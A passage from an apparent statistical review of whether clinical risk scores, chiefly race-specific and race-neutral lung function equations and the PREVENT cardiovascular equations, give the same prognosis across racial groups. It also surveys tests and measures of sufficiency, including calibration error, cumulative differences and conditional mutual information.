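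A single hazard ratio inside the margin doesn't show that prognosis is the same if the gap varies with the score or over time. Möllenhoff and Tresch fit a survival curve to each group and calculate confidence limits for the difference between the curves at every moment. They claim equivalence over a period only if the limits stay inside the margin throughout. Researchers can apply the same rule across scores. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because they can claim equivalence only if every test succeeds. But few patients have very high or very low scores, so the limits are wide at those scores and a study can often show equivalence only in the middle of the range.

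### Why a continuous score needs an extra assumption

With a three-level score, a researcher can compare the groups at each level and combine the results. With enough patients, this test rarely rejects a sufficient score and usually detects an insufficient one. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test exists for a continuous score without further assumptions. A test that rejects every possible sufficient score at most 5% of the time also rejects every insufficient score at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. They note that the result still holds when one of the variables is a group label.

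The proof works by hiding the group in the score. Suppose a calculator gives risks to two decimal places, and patients with the same score have different risks in the two groups. Now add a third decimal, 1 for everyone in group 1 and 2 for everyone in group 2, so that 15.37% becomes 15.371% or 15.372%. The new score reveals the patient's group, so knowing the group adds nothing to it, and the new score is sufficient. But the data have barely changed. A test that rejected the old score 80% of the time will reject the new one about as often, and this time it will be wrong. (A test could in principle look at the third decimal, but Shah and Peters show that for any given test there is some way of hiding the group that defeats it.)

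A similar trick defeats equivalence testing. Suppose we take a sufficient score and set its third decimal to 1 for patients who die in group 1 or live in group 2, and to 2 for everyone else. At any exact score, all the patients from one group now die and all those from the other live, yet the data look almost the same as before.

No real score behaves like this. We can rule it out by making the mild assumption that risk changes gradually with the score within each group. It would be strange if patients who can blow out 2.50 litres had a very different prognosis from those who can blow out 2.51. But the theorem implies that the data can't confirm this assumption, so it has to come from medical knowledge. A researcher who fits a straight line assumes much more than one who fits a flexible curve. The theorem doesn't apply to a rounded score, but rounding changes the question, because merging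 levels can itself create a difference between groups.

Shah and Peters propose a test with relatively weak assumptions, the generalised covariance measure. The researcher predicts the outcome from the score, and separately predicts the group from the score, using any regression method. For each patient i, the two prediction errors are multiplied:

$$R_i = \big(Y_i - \hat f(S_i)\big)\big(A_i - \hat g(S_i)\big), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

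If the score is sufficient, the errors are uncorrelated and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. This mainly requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, so each regression can be fairly imprecise. However, T depends on an average of the signed gap between the groups, so a gap that changes direction between scores can cancel out and go undetected.

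### Measuring the size of the gap

Besides testing whether a score is sufficient, researchers want to measure how far it is from being sufficient. Two examples from earlier sections show how the common measures differ. The first is the race-blind blood pressure score, where group 2 has twice group 1's risk at each score. The second is the logistic example in which the gap reverses. Group 2's risk there is 3.1 percentage points lower than group 1's at a score of 1, the same at 2, and 9.6 points higher at 3. Suppose 50%, 34% and 16% of each group have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the calculator prints the average of the two groups' risks at each score.

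| Measure | Blood pressure score | Score with a reversing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, group 1 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Calibration error, group 2 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Average gap, with its sign | 7.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Average absolute gap | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Largest cumulative difference (Kuiper) | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.0097 bits | 0.0022 bits |

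**Calibration error** is the average distance between predicted and observed risk within a group. Researchers usually sort the group's n patients into bins by score and calculate

$$\text{ECE}_a = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar Y_b - \bar S_b\big|,$$

where bin b has n_b patients with an average outcome of Ȳ_b and an average score of S̄_b. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, want this error to be similar in every group. However, both examples in the table meet that condition exactly and still fail sufficiency. The errors are the same size but in opposite directions, too high for one group and too low for the other.

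The error also tends to be larger in small groups, even when calibration is equally good. Chance moves each bin's observed rate away from the true risk, and because the error uses absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling out. For a perfectly calibrated score with ten bins and risks around 15%, the expected error is about 0.6 percentage points in a group of 20,000 patients and 4.0 points in a group of 500.

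Petersen and colleagues reduce this bias in two ways. They use squared errors and subtract the part that chance would produce, which in each bin is about Ȳ_b(1 − Ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1). They also use as many bins as they can while keeping at least ten people in each and observed rates that rise from each bin to the next. In simulations, the combination was less biased than the measures they compared it with. Still, in data on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, they found the results for small groups too uncertain to say whether the model treated those groups fairly.

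**The average absolute gap** compares the groups with each other instead of with the prediction, so errors in opposite directions add up:

$$\int \big|P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=2) - P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=1)\big|\,f(s)\,ds.$$

Here f(s) is the share of patients with score s. Becker and colleagues propose this measure of sufficiency as part of a set of distance-based measures. Their measures of independence and separation are Wasserstein distances, which describe how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The sufficiency measure isn't a Wasserstein distance, because it compares outcomes at the same score. It is zero only if the event rates match at practically every score, and relabelling the score doesn't change it. They also report how much of the gap favours each group, which distinguishes a consistent gap from one that changes direction across scores.

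The weighting can change the result. For a model of income, the gap between men and women was 0.052 when each person counted equally and 0.105 when each part of the score range counted equally. The measure also has the same problem with noise as calibration error. In a credit dataset of 1,000 people, Becker and colleagues found a gap of 0.29 between men and women that was not significant (p = 0.35). In the income data, with 32,561 people, a gap of 0.05 was significant. The credit model looks almost six times worse than the income model by this measure, even though chance could explain its whole gap.

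**Cumulative differences** avoid bins. Tygert (2024), in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, sorts all patients by score and divides the list wherever the group changes, which produces alternating runs of patients from each group. He then compares the average outcomes of neighbouring runs and adds up the differences from the lowest score to the highest:

$$C_j = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{j} D_k T_k}{\sum_{k} T_k}, \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_j C_j - \min_j C_j.$$

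D_k is the k-th difference between the groups, always taken in the same direction, and T_k is its weight. On a graph of C, the slope over any stretch of scores is the average gap there. If the score is sufficient, the line fluctuates around zero. The Kuiper statistic is the largest total difference over any stretch, so it can detect both a large gap in a narrow range and a small gap across a wide one.

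Tygert applied the method to a US health survey of 396,326 people, with body mass index as the score and kidney disease as the outcome. Among people with an index above 25, those who had taken an HIV test were more likely to have kidney disease than those who hadn't, but among people with an index below 20, they were much less likely to have it. Ordinary binned plots showed the same reversal, but its apparent size depended strongly on the number of bins.

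The Kuiper statistic gives less weight to a gap that changes direction. For the reversing score in the table, it is 1.5 points, half the average absolute gap, and it could be almost zero for a gap that reversed many times. The method also requires every patient to have a different score, so Tygert breaks ties by adding small random amounts, which makes the results vary slightly. An earlier version, in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020), compares one group with everybody. Since everybody includes that group, the difference is smaller than the gap between groups (3.5 points instead of 7.0 for the blood pressure score). *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) shows how to turn these statistics into p-values, but a high p-value is no better evidence of equality here than in other tests.

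**Conditional mutual information** measures how much the group reveals about the outcome once the score is known:

$$I(Y; A \mid S) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{P(Y \mid S, A)}{P(Y \mid S)}\right].$$

This measure is zero exactly when the score is sufficient, whatever the type of outcome. For measured outcomes, it can therefore detect a difference in spread even when the averages are equal, which the other measures miss. Steinberg and colleagues used a version scaled from 0 to 1 in the simulation described in the first section.

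The numbers are hard to interpret because a value near zero can accompany a large difference in risk. With the blood pressure score, one group has twice the other's risk at every score, but the value is only 0.0097 bits, or about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. Small samples also inflate the estimate. With 1,000 patients in ten score bands and no true difference, the simplest estimate averages about 0.007 bits, close to the true value for the blood pressure score.

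For survival times, Mack, Möllenhoff and Dobler (2026), in *A Better Comparison under right-censoring*, use the average distance between two survival curves up to a time τ:

$$\Delta_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau |S_1(t) - S_2(t)|\,dt,$$

where S₁(t) and S₂(t) are the shares of each group still alive at time t. They turn it into an equivalence test by requiring the upper confidence limit to lie below a margin. The test doesn't assume proportional hazards. It also works when the curves coincide for part of the time, a case in which the ordinary bootstrap, the usual way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data, can fail. That case matters here because the curves of a sufficient score coincide completely.

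The test compares whole groups, so a researcher studying sufficiency has to apply it to patients with similar scores. It also averages over time, so it can miss a short but serious gap. In the first section's example, two groups have the same ten-year risk of 15% but different survival curves. Suppose group 1's deaths occur evenly over the ten years, while four fifths of group 2's occur in the first two. The average distance between the curves is 4.5 percentage points, so the groups would count as equivalent at a margin of 5 points in a large enough study. But after two years, 12% of group 2 have died, compared with 3% of group 1.

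## What did the lung function studies find?

Black and White Americans of the same age, sex and height who can blow out the same volume of air die at about the same rate. But among people with the same race-specific score, Black participants die at a higher rate. Only two studies directly compared mortality at equal volume, and the larger one rules out a difference much above 15%. Several other studies often cited as support measured something else, usually how accurately a score predicts outcomes.

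### From litres to a score

In a lung function test, the patient takes a deep breath and blows as hard and long as possible into a machine called a spirometer. The total volume that comes out is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume in the first second is FEV1. Tall people have bigger lungs and lung function declines with age, so 2.6 litres may be healthy for one person and a sign of disease in another. Laboratories therefore compare the measurement with the value a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

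Percent predicted is the measured volume divided by the predicted one, times 100. The z-score also allows for how much healthy people vary. In the GLI equations it is

$$z = \frac{(V/M)^{L} - 1}{L\,C},$$

where V is the measured volume, M is the median for healthy people like the patient, C is their relative spread, and L corrects for skewness. A patient at the median has a z-score of 0. The lower limit of normal is a z-score of about −1.64, and by definition 5% of healthy people fall below it.

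Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, fitted equations with and without race to data from 3,700 healthy American adults who had never smoked. Their coefficients give the following results for a 50-year-old man 175 cm tall with an FEV1 of 2.6 litres.

| Equation | Predicted FEV1 | Percent predicted | Lower limit of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
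| With race, for a White man | 3.71 L | 70% | 3.00 L |
| With race, for a Black man | 3.13 L | 83% | 2.46 L |
| Without race | 3.55 L | 73% | 2.71 L |

If he is Black and the laboratory uses the race-specific equation, his result is normal. With either of the other two equations, it is abnormal.

### From GLI-2012 to GLI-Global

Adjusting for race became standard fairly recently. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a 1990 survey of 181 North American laboratories in which 53% did not adjust for race, and most of the others applied a fixed correction factor. The American Thoracic Society (ATS) and the European Respiratory Society began recommending race-specific equations in 2005.

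GLI-2012 gave each of its four named groups its own predictions. In *Multi-ethnic reference values for spirometry for the 3–95-yr age range*, Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues started with more than 160,000 data points from 33 countries and kept 97,759 records of healthy nonsmokers. According to a table by Non and colleagues, the sample used for the final equations had 57,395 White and 3,545 Black participants.

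GLI-Global, from 2022, uses the same data but doesn't take race as an input. Its developers weighted the records to make each of the four groups contribute equally, so one Black participant counts about as much as 16 White participants. Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimate that its predicted FEV1 for Black adults lies 62% of the way from the GLI-2012 value for Black people to the one for White people. The ATS recommended GLI-Global for all patients in April 2023 (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*).

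### Death rates at the same volume

Burney and Hooper (2012) compared Black and White participants of the same age, sex, height and FVC in litres in four US communities. The hazard ratio for death, Black against White, was 1.24 in men (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.69) and 0.96 in women (0.66 to 1.38). Neither difference is statistically significant, but as the previous section showed with the men's result, an interval this wide rules out little. Pooling the two estimates gives a hazard ratio of about 1.12, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.41. The pooled estimate would pass an equivalence test only with a margin above 1.36, which is too wide for most clinical purposes. In one of the four communities, all the participants were Black, so the comparison also partly mixes race with place.

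A later and much larger study, *Prognostic implications of differences in forced vital capacity in black and white US adults* (Gaffney, McCormick and colleagues, 2021), used data on 5,294 White and 3,743 Black adults aged 20 to 80 from NHANES III, a nationally representative health survey from 1988 to 1994. The researchers linked these data to the national death register and found that 3,064 of the 9,037 people had died by the end of 2015.

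Average FVC was 4.3 litres in White participants and 3.7 litres in Black participants, who were almost the same height. When the White equation was used for everyone, the averages were 98.3% and 84.5% of the predicted values. With race-specific equations, they were 98.3% and 101.1%, so Black participants appeared to have slightly better lung function than White participants.

Gaffney and colleagues then fitted twelve Cox regressions, combining four ways of handling lung function with three sets of other adjustments. The hazard ratios below compare Black with White participants.

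| Lung function in the model | Age, sex | Also smoking, weight and illness | Also income and education |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 (1.29–1.65) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.08 (0.95–1.21) |
| FVC in litres, with height | 1.03 (0.91–1.16) | 1.00 (0.90–1.12) | 0.91 (0.80–1.02) |
| Percent predicted, White equation | 1.05 (0.93–1.18) | 1.02 (0.92–1.13) | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Percent predicted, race-specific | 1.52 (1.35–1.70) | 1.32 (1.18–1.47) | 1.15 (1.03–1.29) |

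In the first column, Black participants died at 1.46 times the rate of White participants of the same age and sex. Among people with the same FVC in litres, the ratio was only 1.03, with a 90% interval from about 0.93 to 1.14, so the groups are equivalent at a margin of 1.15 but not at 1.10. If a White participant has a 10% risk of death over some period, this interval implies a risk between about 9.3% and 11.3% for a Black participant with the same FVC. This is much stronger evidence of equal prognosis than a non-significant result alone.

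Among people with the same race-specific percent predicted, the hazard ratio for death was 1.52 for Black participants relative to White participants. At the same score, a 10% risk of death for a White participant corresponds to a 14.8% risk for a Black participant. The hazard ratio is slightly higher than it was without a lung function measure because the race-specific score makes Black participants look a little healthier than White participants, even though a larger share of Black participants die.

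As the result for litres implies, the race-specific score fails because it assigns the same number to different volumes, and smaller volumes carry higher risk. The size of the failure is roughly predictable. Adjusting for a 13.8-point difference in percent predicted by the White equation lowered the hazard ratio from 1.46 to 1.05, which implies about 27% higher mortality for every ten points lower. A Black and a White participant who both score 100% by the race-specific equations are about 16 points apart by the White equation. That gap implies a hazard ratio of around 1.55, close to the 1.52 that Gaffney and colleagues found.

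Adjusting for income and education lowers the ratio at equal litres from 1.00 to 0.91 and the ratio at equal race-specific scores from 1.32 to 1.15. (The models with income also exclude 650 people, mostly because their income was unknown, so some of the shift could come from the change of sample.) The equal death rates at equal volume therefore seem to be partly the result of two differences that offset each other. Black participants had lower incomes and less education, but at the same volume and income their mortality was, if anything, slightly lower than that of White participants. After the adjustment, the two ratios are also about equally far from 1, since 0.91 is proportionally as far below 1 as 1.10 is above it. The case for preferring litres to race-specific scores is therefore much weaker when only people with similar incomes are compared.

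The first column is still the most relevant to a doctor who knows a patient's age, sex, height and lung function but not their income. Gaffney and colleagues treat the income models as a sensitivity check because racial differences in income stem from slavery and discrimination, so adjusting for income may remove part of the harm under study.

Even the result in the first column has limits. None of the twelve models includes a product term between race and FVC, so a mortality gap that changes direction between low and high volumes could go unnoticed. The participants were sampled from the general population, not from patients with lung disease. The outcome was death from any cause, and chronic lower respiratory disease was the main cause of only 6.0% of deaths among White participants and 3.1% among Black participants. Equal overall mortality therefore doesn't show that the same FVC means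 the same risk of dying from lung disease.

### Every race-neutral equation gets the same result

These results might seem to favour the White equation, since Gaffney and colleagues used it and it passed. But any race-neutral equation would have done as well. Take people of one age, sex and height, and call those characteristics x. A race-neutral equation has one predicted value for all of them, so percent predicted is just litres multiplied by a constant. The z-score is a more complicated function of litres, but it too rises steadily with volume. Each score s = g(v) then corresponds to exactly one volume v, and

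$$P(Y \mid S = g(v),\, X = x,\, A = a) = P(Y \mid V = v,\, X = x,\, A = a).$$

At a fixed age, sex and height, comparing Black and White people with the same score is therefore the same as comparing those with the same volume. This means that GLI-Global, the GLI-2012 equation for "Other", and the White or Black equation applied to everyone all pass the test if litres pass and fail it otherwise. The small difference between 1.03 and 1.05 in the table arises because the regression combines people of all ages, and a straight line in litres then has a slightly different shape from a straight line in percent predicted.

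This argument doesn't apply to race-specific equations. In the example above, an FEV1 of 2.6 litres is 83% of the predicted value for a Black man, and 3.1 litres is 83% for a White man of the same age and height.

The choice among race-neutral equations still has large consequences. Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, applied three GLI-2012 equations to the same people in the 2007–2012 rounds of NHANES. FEV1 was abnormal in 36.9% of Black participants under the White equation, 21.3% under the "Other" equation and 9.3% under the Black equation. People below the limit died at 2.6, 2.8 and 3.5 times the rate of those above it, respectively. A stricter limit selects fewer and sicker people, so the rising ratios don't show which limit is right. Ekström and Mannino acknowledge that their analysis can't determine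 which common equation to use.

Neither Burney and Hooper nor Gaffney and colleagues compared the equations on the score alone, without holding age, sex and height fixed. That comparison could give different results, and probably would in NHANES III, where the Black participants were on average four years younger than the White ones.

### Studies of prediction accuracy

Much of the remaining evidence concerns whether race-specific scores predict outcomes better than race-neutral ones. Adibi and Sadatsafavi summarize two such studies from 2022. McCormack and colleagues found that FEV1 z-scores from the GLI-2012 "Other" equation predicted long-term survival in NHANES III better than race-specific z-scores did. Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues found that race-specific equations were no more accurate than the "Other" equation at predicting hospital admissions and deaths from lower respiratory disease.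 According to NEJM Journal Watch, that study included 3,344 American adults (average age 65) who had no known chronic lower respiratory disease when tested.

Results were similar for other outcomes. Non and colleagues found no advantage for race-specific equations in models of breathlessness or chest scan abnormalities. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that Diao and colleagues (2024) compared GLI-2012 and GLI-Global on 11 clinical outcomes and found similar accuracy. In Ekström and Mannino's study, the C statistic for mortality was 0.77 with either kind of equation, and both kinds classified 71% of people correctly for breathlessness. Those models also included age, sex and body mass index, and age predicts death so well that the choice of lung function equation could make little difference.

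These findings answer the practical worry that dropping race would make lung function scores less useful for prediction. They don't show that the same score means the same prognosis across racial groups, because the C statistic measures only how well a score ranks people by risk.

Ekström and Mannino also made a comparison that comes closer to testing sufficiency. Among people whose FEV1 was normal by the White equation, Black and White participants had similarly low rates of breathlessness and death. This comparison treats a very broad range of scores as one group. Only about 3% of participants died before the end of 2015, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in mortality. Black participants whose FEV1 was normal by the Black equation but not by the White one had 1.87 times the mortality (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.46) and 48% more breathlessness than people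 who were normal by the White equation. This shows that a reduced volume carries a worse prognosis even when the race-specific equation classes it as normal.

### A crude equation that predicts death best

Adibi and Sadatsafavi showed that accuracy can be misleading here. They computed FEV1 z-scores in three ways for survey participants who had smoked, had a respiratory diagnosis or had respiratory symptoms. The first two ways used GLI-2012 and GLI-Global, and the third used a deliberately crude equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everybody, whatever their age, sex or height. The table shows the AUC for several outcomes.

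| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 20 years | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Overnight hospital admission in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

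The crude equation is useless for judging whether someone's lungs are healthy, yet it predicts death far better than the other two, mainly because its score is partly a measure of age. The race-free equation of Non and colleagues predicts an FEV1 of about 3.9 litres for a healthy 40-year-old man who is 175 cm tall, and 2.9 litres for a healthy 70-year-old man of the same height. A proper reference equation is designed to remove the effect of age, so it gives both men a percent predicted of 100%. The crude equation gives the older man a much lower score, and he is also much more likely to die within ten years. For outcomes that depend less on age, such as wheezing, the crude equation has no advantage.

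The same mechanism may explain why GLI-Global predicts death somewhat better than GLI-2012. GLI-Global z-scores still contain the difference in average lung volume between racial groups, and those groups also differ in mortality at a given age. If so, the better AUC shows that the score contains information about race, not that the equation estimates healthy lung function better. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that accuracy in predicting outcomes can mislead researchers about whether a reference equation is valid. They add that validity can't be checked directly in patients with lung disease, because nobody can observe what their lung function would have been if they were healthy.

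Their experiment doesn't weaken the findings at equal volume, because those comparisons hold age and sex fixed. Among people of the same age, sex and height, the crude score is FEV1 in litres on another scale, so all race-neutral scores satisfy sufficiency or none do.

### Later decline, and evidence from other countries

Vyas and colleagues studied what happens to patients whose result changes from normal to abnormal, or the reverse, under GLI-Global. They used repeated tests from 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020, including 988 Black and 22,297 White patients. They reasoned that if the new classification is right, Black patients whose results become abnormal should lose lung function faster than those whose results stay normal.

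| Patients, by FEV1 | Normal by both equations | Changed by GLI-Global | Abnormal by both equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black: yearly loss of FEV1 | 1.59% | 2.06% (normal to abnormal) | 1.89% |
| White: yearly loss of FEV1 | 1.97% | 1.82% (abnormal to normal) | 2.45% |

The pattern fits what Vyas and colleagues expected, but the evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the new classifications are accurate. Only 110 Black patients changed category, and the 95% confidence interval for their yearly loss runs from 0.64% to 3.47%, which includes the rates of both other groups. None of the differences was statistically significant. FVC didn't follow the expected pattern either, since Black patients reclassified as abnormal lost 1.08% a year, slightly less than the 1.16% among those who stayed normal. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or dropped out,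 but they had no mortality data to check this.

The study also compares patients within each race, whereas sufficiency concerns patients of different races with the same score. The columns of the table are slightly closer to a test of sufficiency, because they compare Black and White patients in the same category. Black patients lost FEV1 more slowly than White patients in the group that was normal by both equations and in the group that was abnormal by both. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the categories cover different volumes in each race, so these figures don't establish whether sufficiency holds.

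The newest study extends beyond the United States. Burney, Bagkeris and colleagues (2026), in *A cohort study of forced vital capacity, airway obstruction, and survival*, followed 9,927 adults aged 40 and over for an average of 8.7 years. The survival analysis used 16 sites, in countries including Malawi, Pakistan and Iceland, and 1,120 participants died of causes other than accidents or violence. Among people of similar age, height, weight and smoking status, each extra litre of forced vital capacity was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.52 in men (0.38 to 0.71) and 0.59 in women (0.44 to 0.80). These ratios didn't differ significantly between world regions (p = 0.21 for men and 0.50 for women). Burney and colleagues conclude that regional adjustments to lung function standards are inappropriate for prognosis.

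The study did not test enough to support that conclusion. In the regressions described earlier, one term measures the gap between groups at a given score, and a product term measures whether the effect of the score differs between groups. Burney and colleagues examined only the second kind of difference. They fitted a separate model at each site, so each site had its own baseline death rate. Suppose mortality halves with every extra litre of FVC in two regions, but people in one region die at twice the rate of people in the other at every volume. The hazard ratio per litre is 0.5 in both regions, even though the same FVC carries twice the risk in one of them.

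Baseline death rates varied widely. Among men, they ranged from about 500 deaths per 100,000 a year at the site in Benin, where average FVC was 3.30 litres, to nearly 4,000 in Estonia, where it was 4.51 litres. The Estonian men were seven years older on average, which accounts for part of the gap. A test of sufficiency would compare death rates between regions at the same age, height and FVC, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The p-values are also weak evidence that the slopes are equal, because the hazard ratios varied considerably between sites.

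The studies on mortality and later decline therefore bear on sufficiency to very different degrees.

| Study | What it compares | Does it test sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|
| Burney and Hooper (2012) | Black and White mortality at the same FVC, age, sex and height | Yes, but imprecisely |
| Gaffney and colleagues | The same, and also at the same percent predicted | Yes |
| Ekström and Mannino | Accuracy of two kinds of equation; outcomes among people with normal results | Only the second comparison, and roughly |
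| McCormack and colleagues (2022) | Accuracy in predicting survival | No |
| Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues (2022) | Accuracy in predicting respiratory admissions and deaths | No |
| Vyas and colleagues | Later decline within each race | No |
| Burney and colleagues | Effect of FVC on mortality in each region | Only whether the effect of FVC varies |

### Which criterion does each score meet?

Adibi and Sadatsafavi apply criteria from fairness research to these findings. They interpret race-specific z-scores and percent predicted values as satisfying independence, because they don't correlate with race, and measurements in litres and race-neutral scores as violating independence but satisfying sufficiency. They expect separation to have limited use in the clinic.

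The label "race-neutral" is confusing at first, because race-neutral equations produce scores that differ by race. With most clinical calculators, the doctor acts on the prediction itself, and leaving race out of the inputs makes that prediction less dependent on race. A lung function equation predicts a normal value, and the doctor acts on the z-score, which measures how far the patient falls below that value. The racial difference stays in the z-score unless the equation includes race.

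In the hospital data of Vyas and colleagues, 42.7% of Black and 42.3% of White patients had an abnormal FEV1 by the race-specific GLI-2012 equations, compared with 53.8% and 34.3% by the race-neutral GLI-Global equations. In other samples, abnormal results by race-specific equations are only approximately independent of race. In NHANES III, for example, 4.8% of Black and 8.8% of White participants had an abnormally low FVC by these equations.

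Independence and sufficiency conflict when groups have different outcomes. Among NHANES III participants of the same age and sex, mortality differed by race by a factor of 1.46, so no score could satisfy both. A score that satisfies independence can't account for any of that difference, which is why adjusting for the race-specific score left the hazard ratio nearly unchanged. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that researchers who knew about this conflict could have anticipated some of what clinical studies later found.

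Their mapping is right about independence, and right that race-specific scores fail sufficiency for mortality. But their claim that litres and race-neutral scores meet sufficiency for both FEV1 and FVC is broader than the evidence. They cite the accuracy studies in support, but the direct comparisons concern FVC and death from any cause in Black and White Americans of the same age, sex and height. Researchers have largely not tested whether the same score means the same prognosis for hospital admission, for Asian or Hispanic patients, or for people who already have lung disease.

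### Quanjer's objection

Philip Quanjer, who led the GLI-2012 project, disputed Burney and Hooper's conclusions from the start. Gaffney and colleagues cite a 2012 letter by Quanjer and three colleagues for the worry that abandoning race-specific equations would lead to harmful overdiagnosis in Black patients. The worry has some basis, because the White equation classified FVC as abnormally low in 39.9% of Black participants in NHANES III, and doctors read a low FVC as a possible sign of restrictive lung disease. Such diseases are rare, and Gaffney and colleagues agree that few of these people are likely to have one.

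Gaffney and colleagues note that equal mortality at equal FVC also doesn't show that small lungs explain why Black Americans die younger. They suggest that low FVC may simply be a general marker of disadvantage. That wouldn't change the finding about prognosis, because sufficiency requires only that people with the same score have the same risk, whether or not the score measures a cause of death.

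Burney and Hooper replied to the letter in the same journal with *Authors' Response to: Ethnically specific norms for ventilatory function* (2012). Burney's more recent work is compatible with part of Quanjer's position. Burney and colleagues reject regional norms for predicting survival but consider them potentially appropriate for diagnosis. A doctor who suspects a specific disease such as sarcoidosis or silicosis needs to know whether the patient's lungs are small compared with those of healthy people in the same population.

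Burney and colleagues would prefer not to rely only on "normal values" for prognosis. They propose either a continuous FVC score calibrated directly against outcomes such as mortality, or limits set at the values where risk or the benefit of treatment justifies action. Either approach would need larger cohorts with good measurements and reliable records of deaths.

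## Do other clinical scores pass, and what repairs those that fail?

Most of the other scores researchers have examined misstate the risk of at least one racial group, but the group and the direction of the error vary. Few studies compare outcomes at equal scores as directly as the best lung function study did. For several models, the closest thing to a test is a table of error rates made for another purpose. Adding race to a model narrows some of the gaps. More complex repairs also help on average, but their effects are hardest to judge in small groups.

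### Cardiovascular risk

The Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013, estimate the ten-year risk of events such as heart attack and stroke, with separate formulas for Black and White men and women. Coots, Linn and colleagues report in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that the equations overestimate risk in every racial and ethnic group. That alone doesn't violate sufficiency, which allows errors that every group shares.

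The American Heart Association's race-blind replacement, PREVENT, adds kidney function as an input and heart failure as an outcome. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested it on 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California, 22,648 of whom developed cardiovascular disease. They sorted patients into tenths by predicted risk and fitted a straight line to the observed rates. A slope of 1.2 means, roughly, that events were 20% more common than predicted. (The log-odds slope described earlier is a different measure.)

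| Group | Patients | Slope, all cardiovascular disease | Slope, atherosclerotic disease | Slope, heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 193,337 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Black | 12,134 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Asian, all | 81,424 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

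Yan and colleagues conclude that PREVENT predicts accurately across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations and outperforms the older equations in every group. But if the fitted lines pass close to zero, their slopes imply that a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 11.8% for White patients, 11.6% for Black patients and 7.3% for Chinese patients. PREVENT therefore comes close to sufficiency between Black and White patients for cardiovascular disease as a whole, but fails between either group and Chinese or Filipino patients. If doctors treat everyone above a fixed score, they will under-treat Black and White patients relative to Chinese and Filipino patients with the same true risk.

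*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample. Mean calibration was 0.84 in 424,277 White patients and 1.18 in 110,855 Asian patients, ranging from 1.04 in Southeast Asian patients to 1.39 in Korean patients. In Pacific Islanders it was 0.86, close to the value for White patients. If these figures are predicted risk divided by observed risk, White patients had about 1.4 times the risk of Asian patients for the same average prediction. The slopes in the Californian data give the same ratio.

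*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) summarizes two other validations in which PREVENT performed worse for Black patients. Among 2.5 million US veterans, the slope was 1.09 overall but 1.29 for Black veterans. Among 406,230 patients at Duke University Health System, PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, people from the poorest neighbourhoods and those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

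The Duke figures may exaggerate the gap because the researchers measured observed risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, which overstates risk when many patients die of other causes. In the earlier example of competing causes of death, this error would make accurate predictions look 4% too low in the group with few other deaths and 20% too low in the group with many. The veterans study used a method that avoids this error, so its gap needs another explanation.

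PREVENT allows for the chance that a patient will die of something else before having a cardiovascular event, but it puts cancer, overdoses, suicides and injuries into a single category. Harris and colleagues argue that it will therefore underestimate cardiovascular risk in groups with many overdose and injury deaths. It is hard to see why the error would go in this direction. If more people in a group die of other causes than PREVENT predicts, fewer live long enough to have a heart attack, so PREVENT should overestimate the group's cardiovascular risk. Harris and colleagues don't say what would reverse this, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the idea directly.

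Underestimating Black patients' risk matters more now that PREVENT is replacing the older equations. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and that a larger share of Black adults than White adults would lose eligibility. Some of these people probably never needed the drugs, because the older equations overestimated risk.

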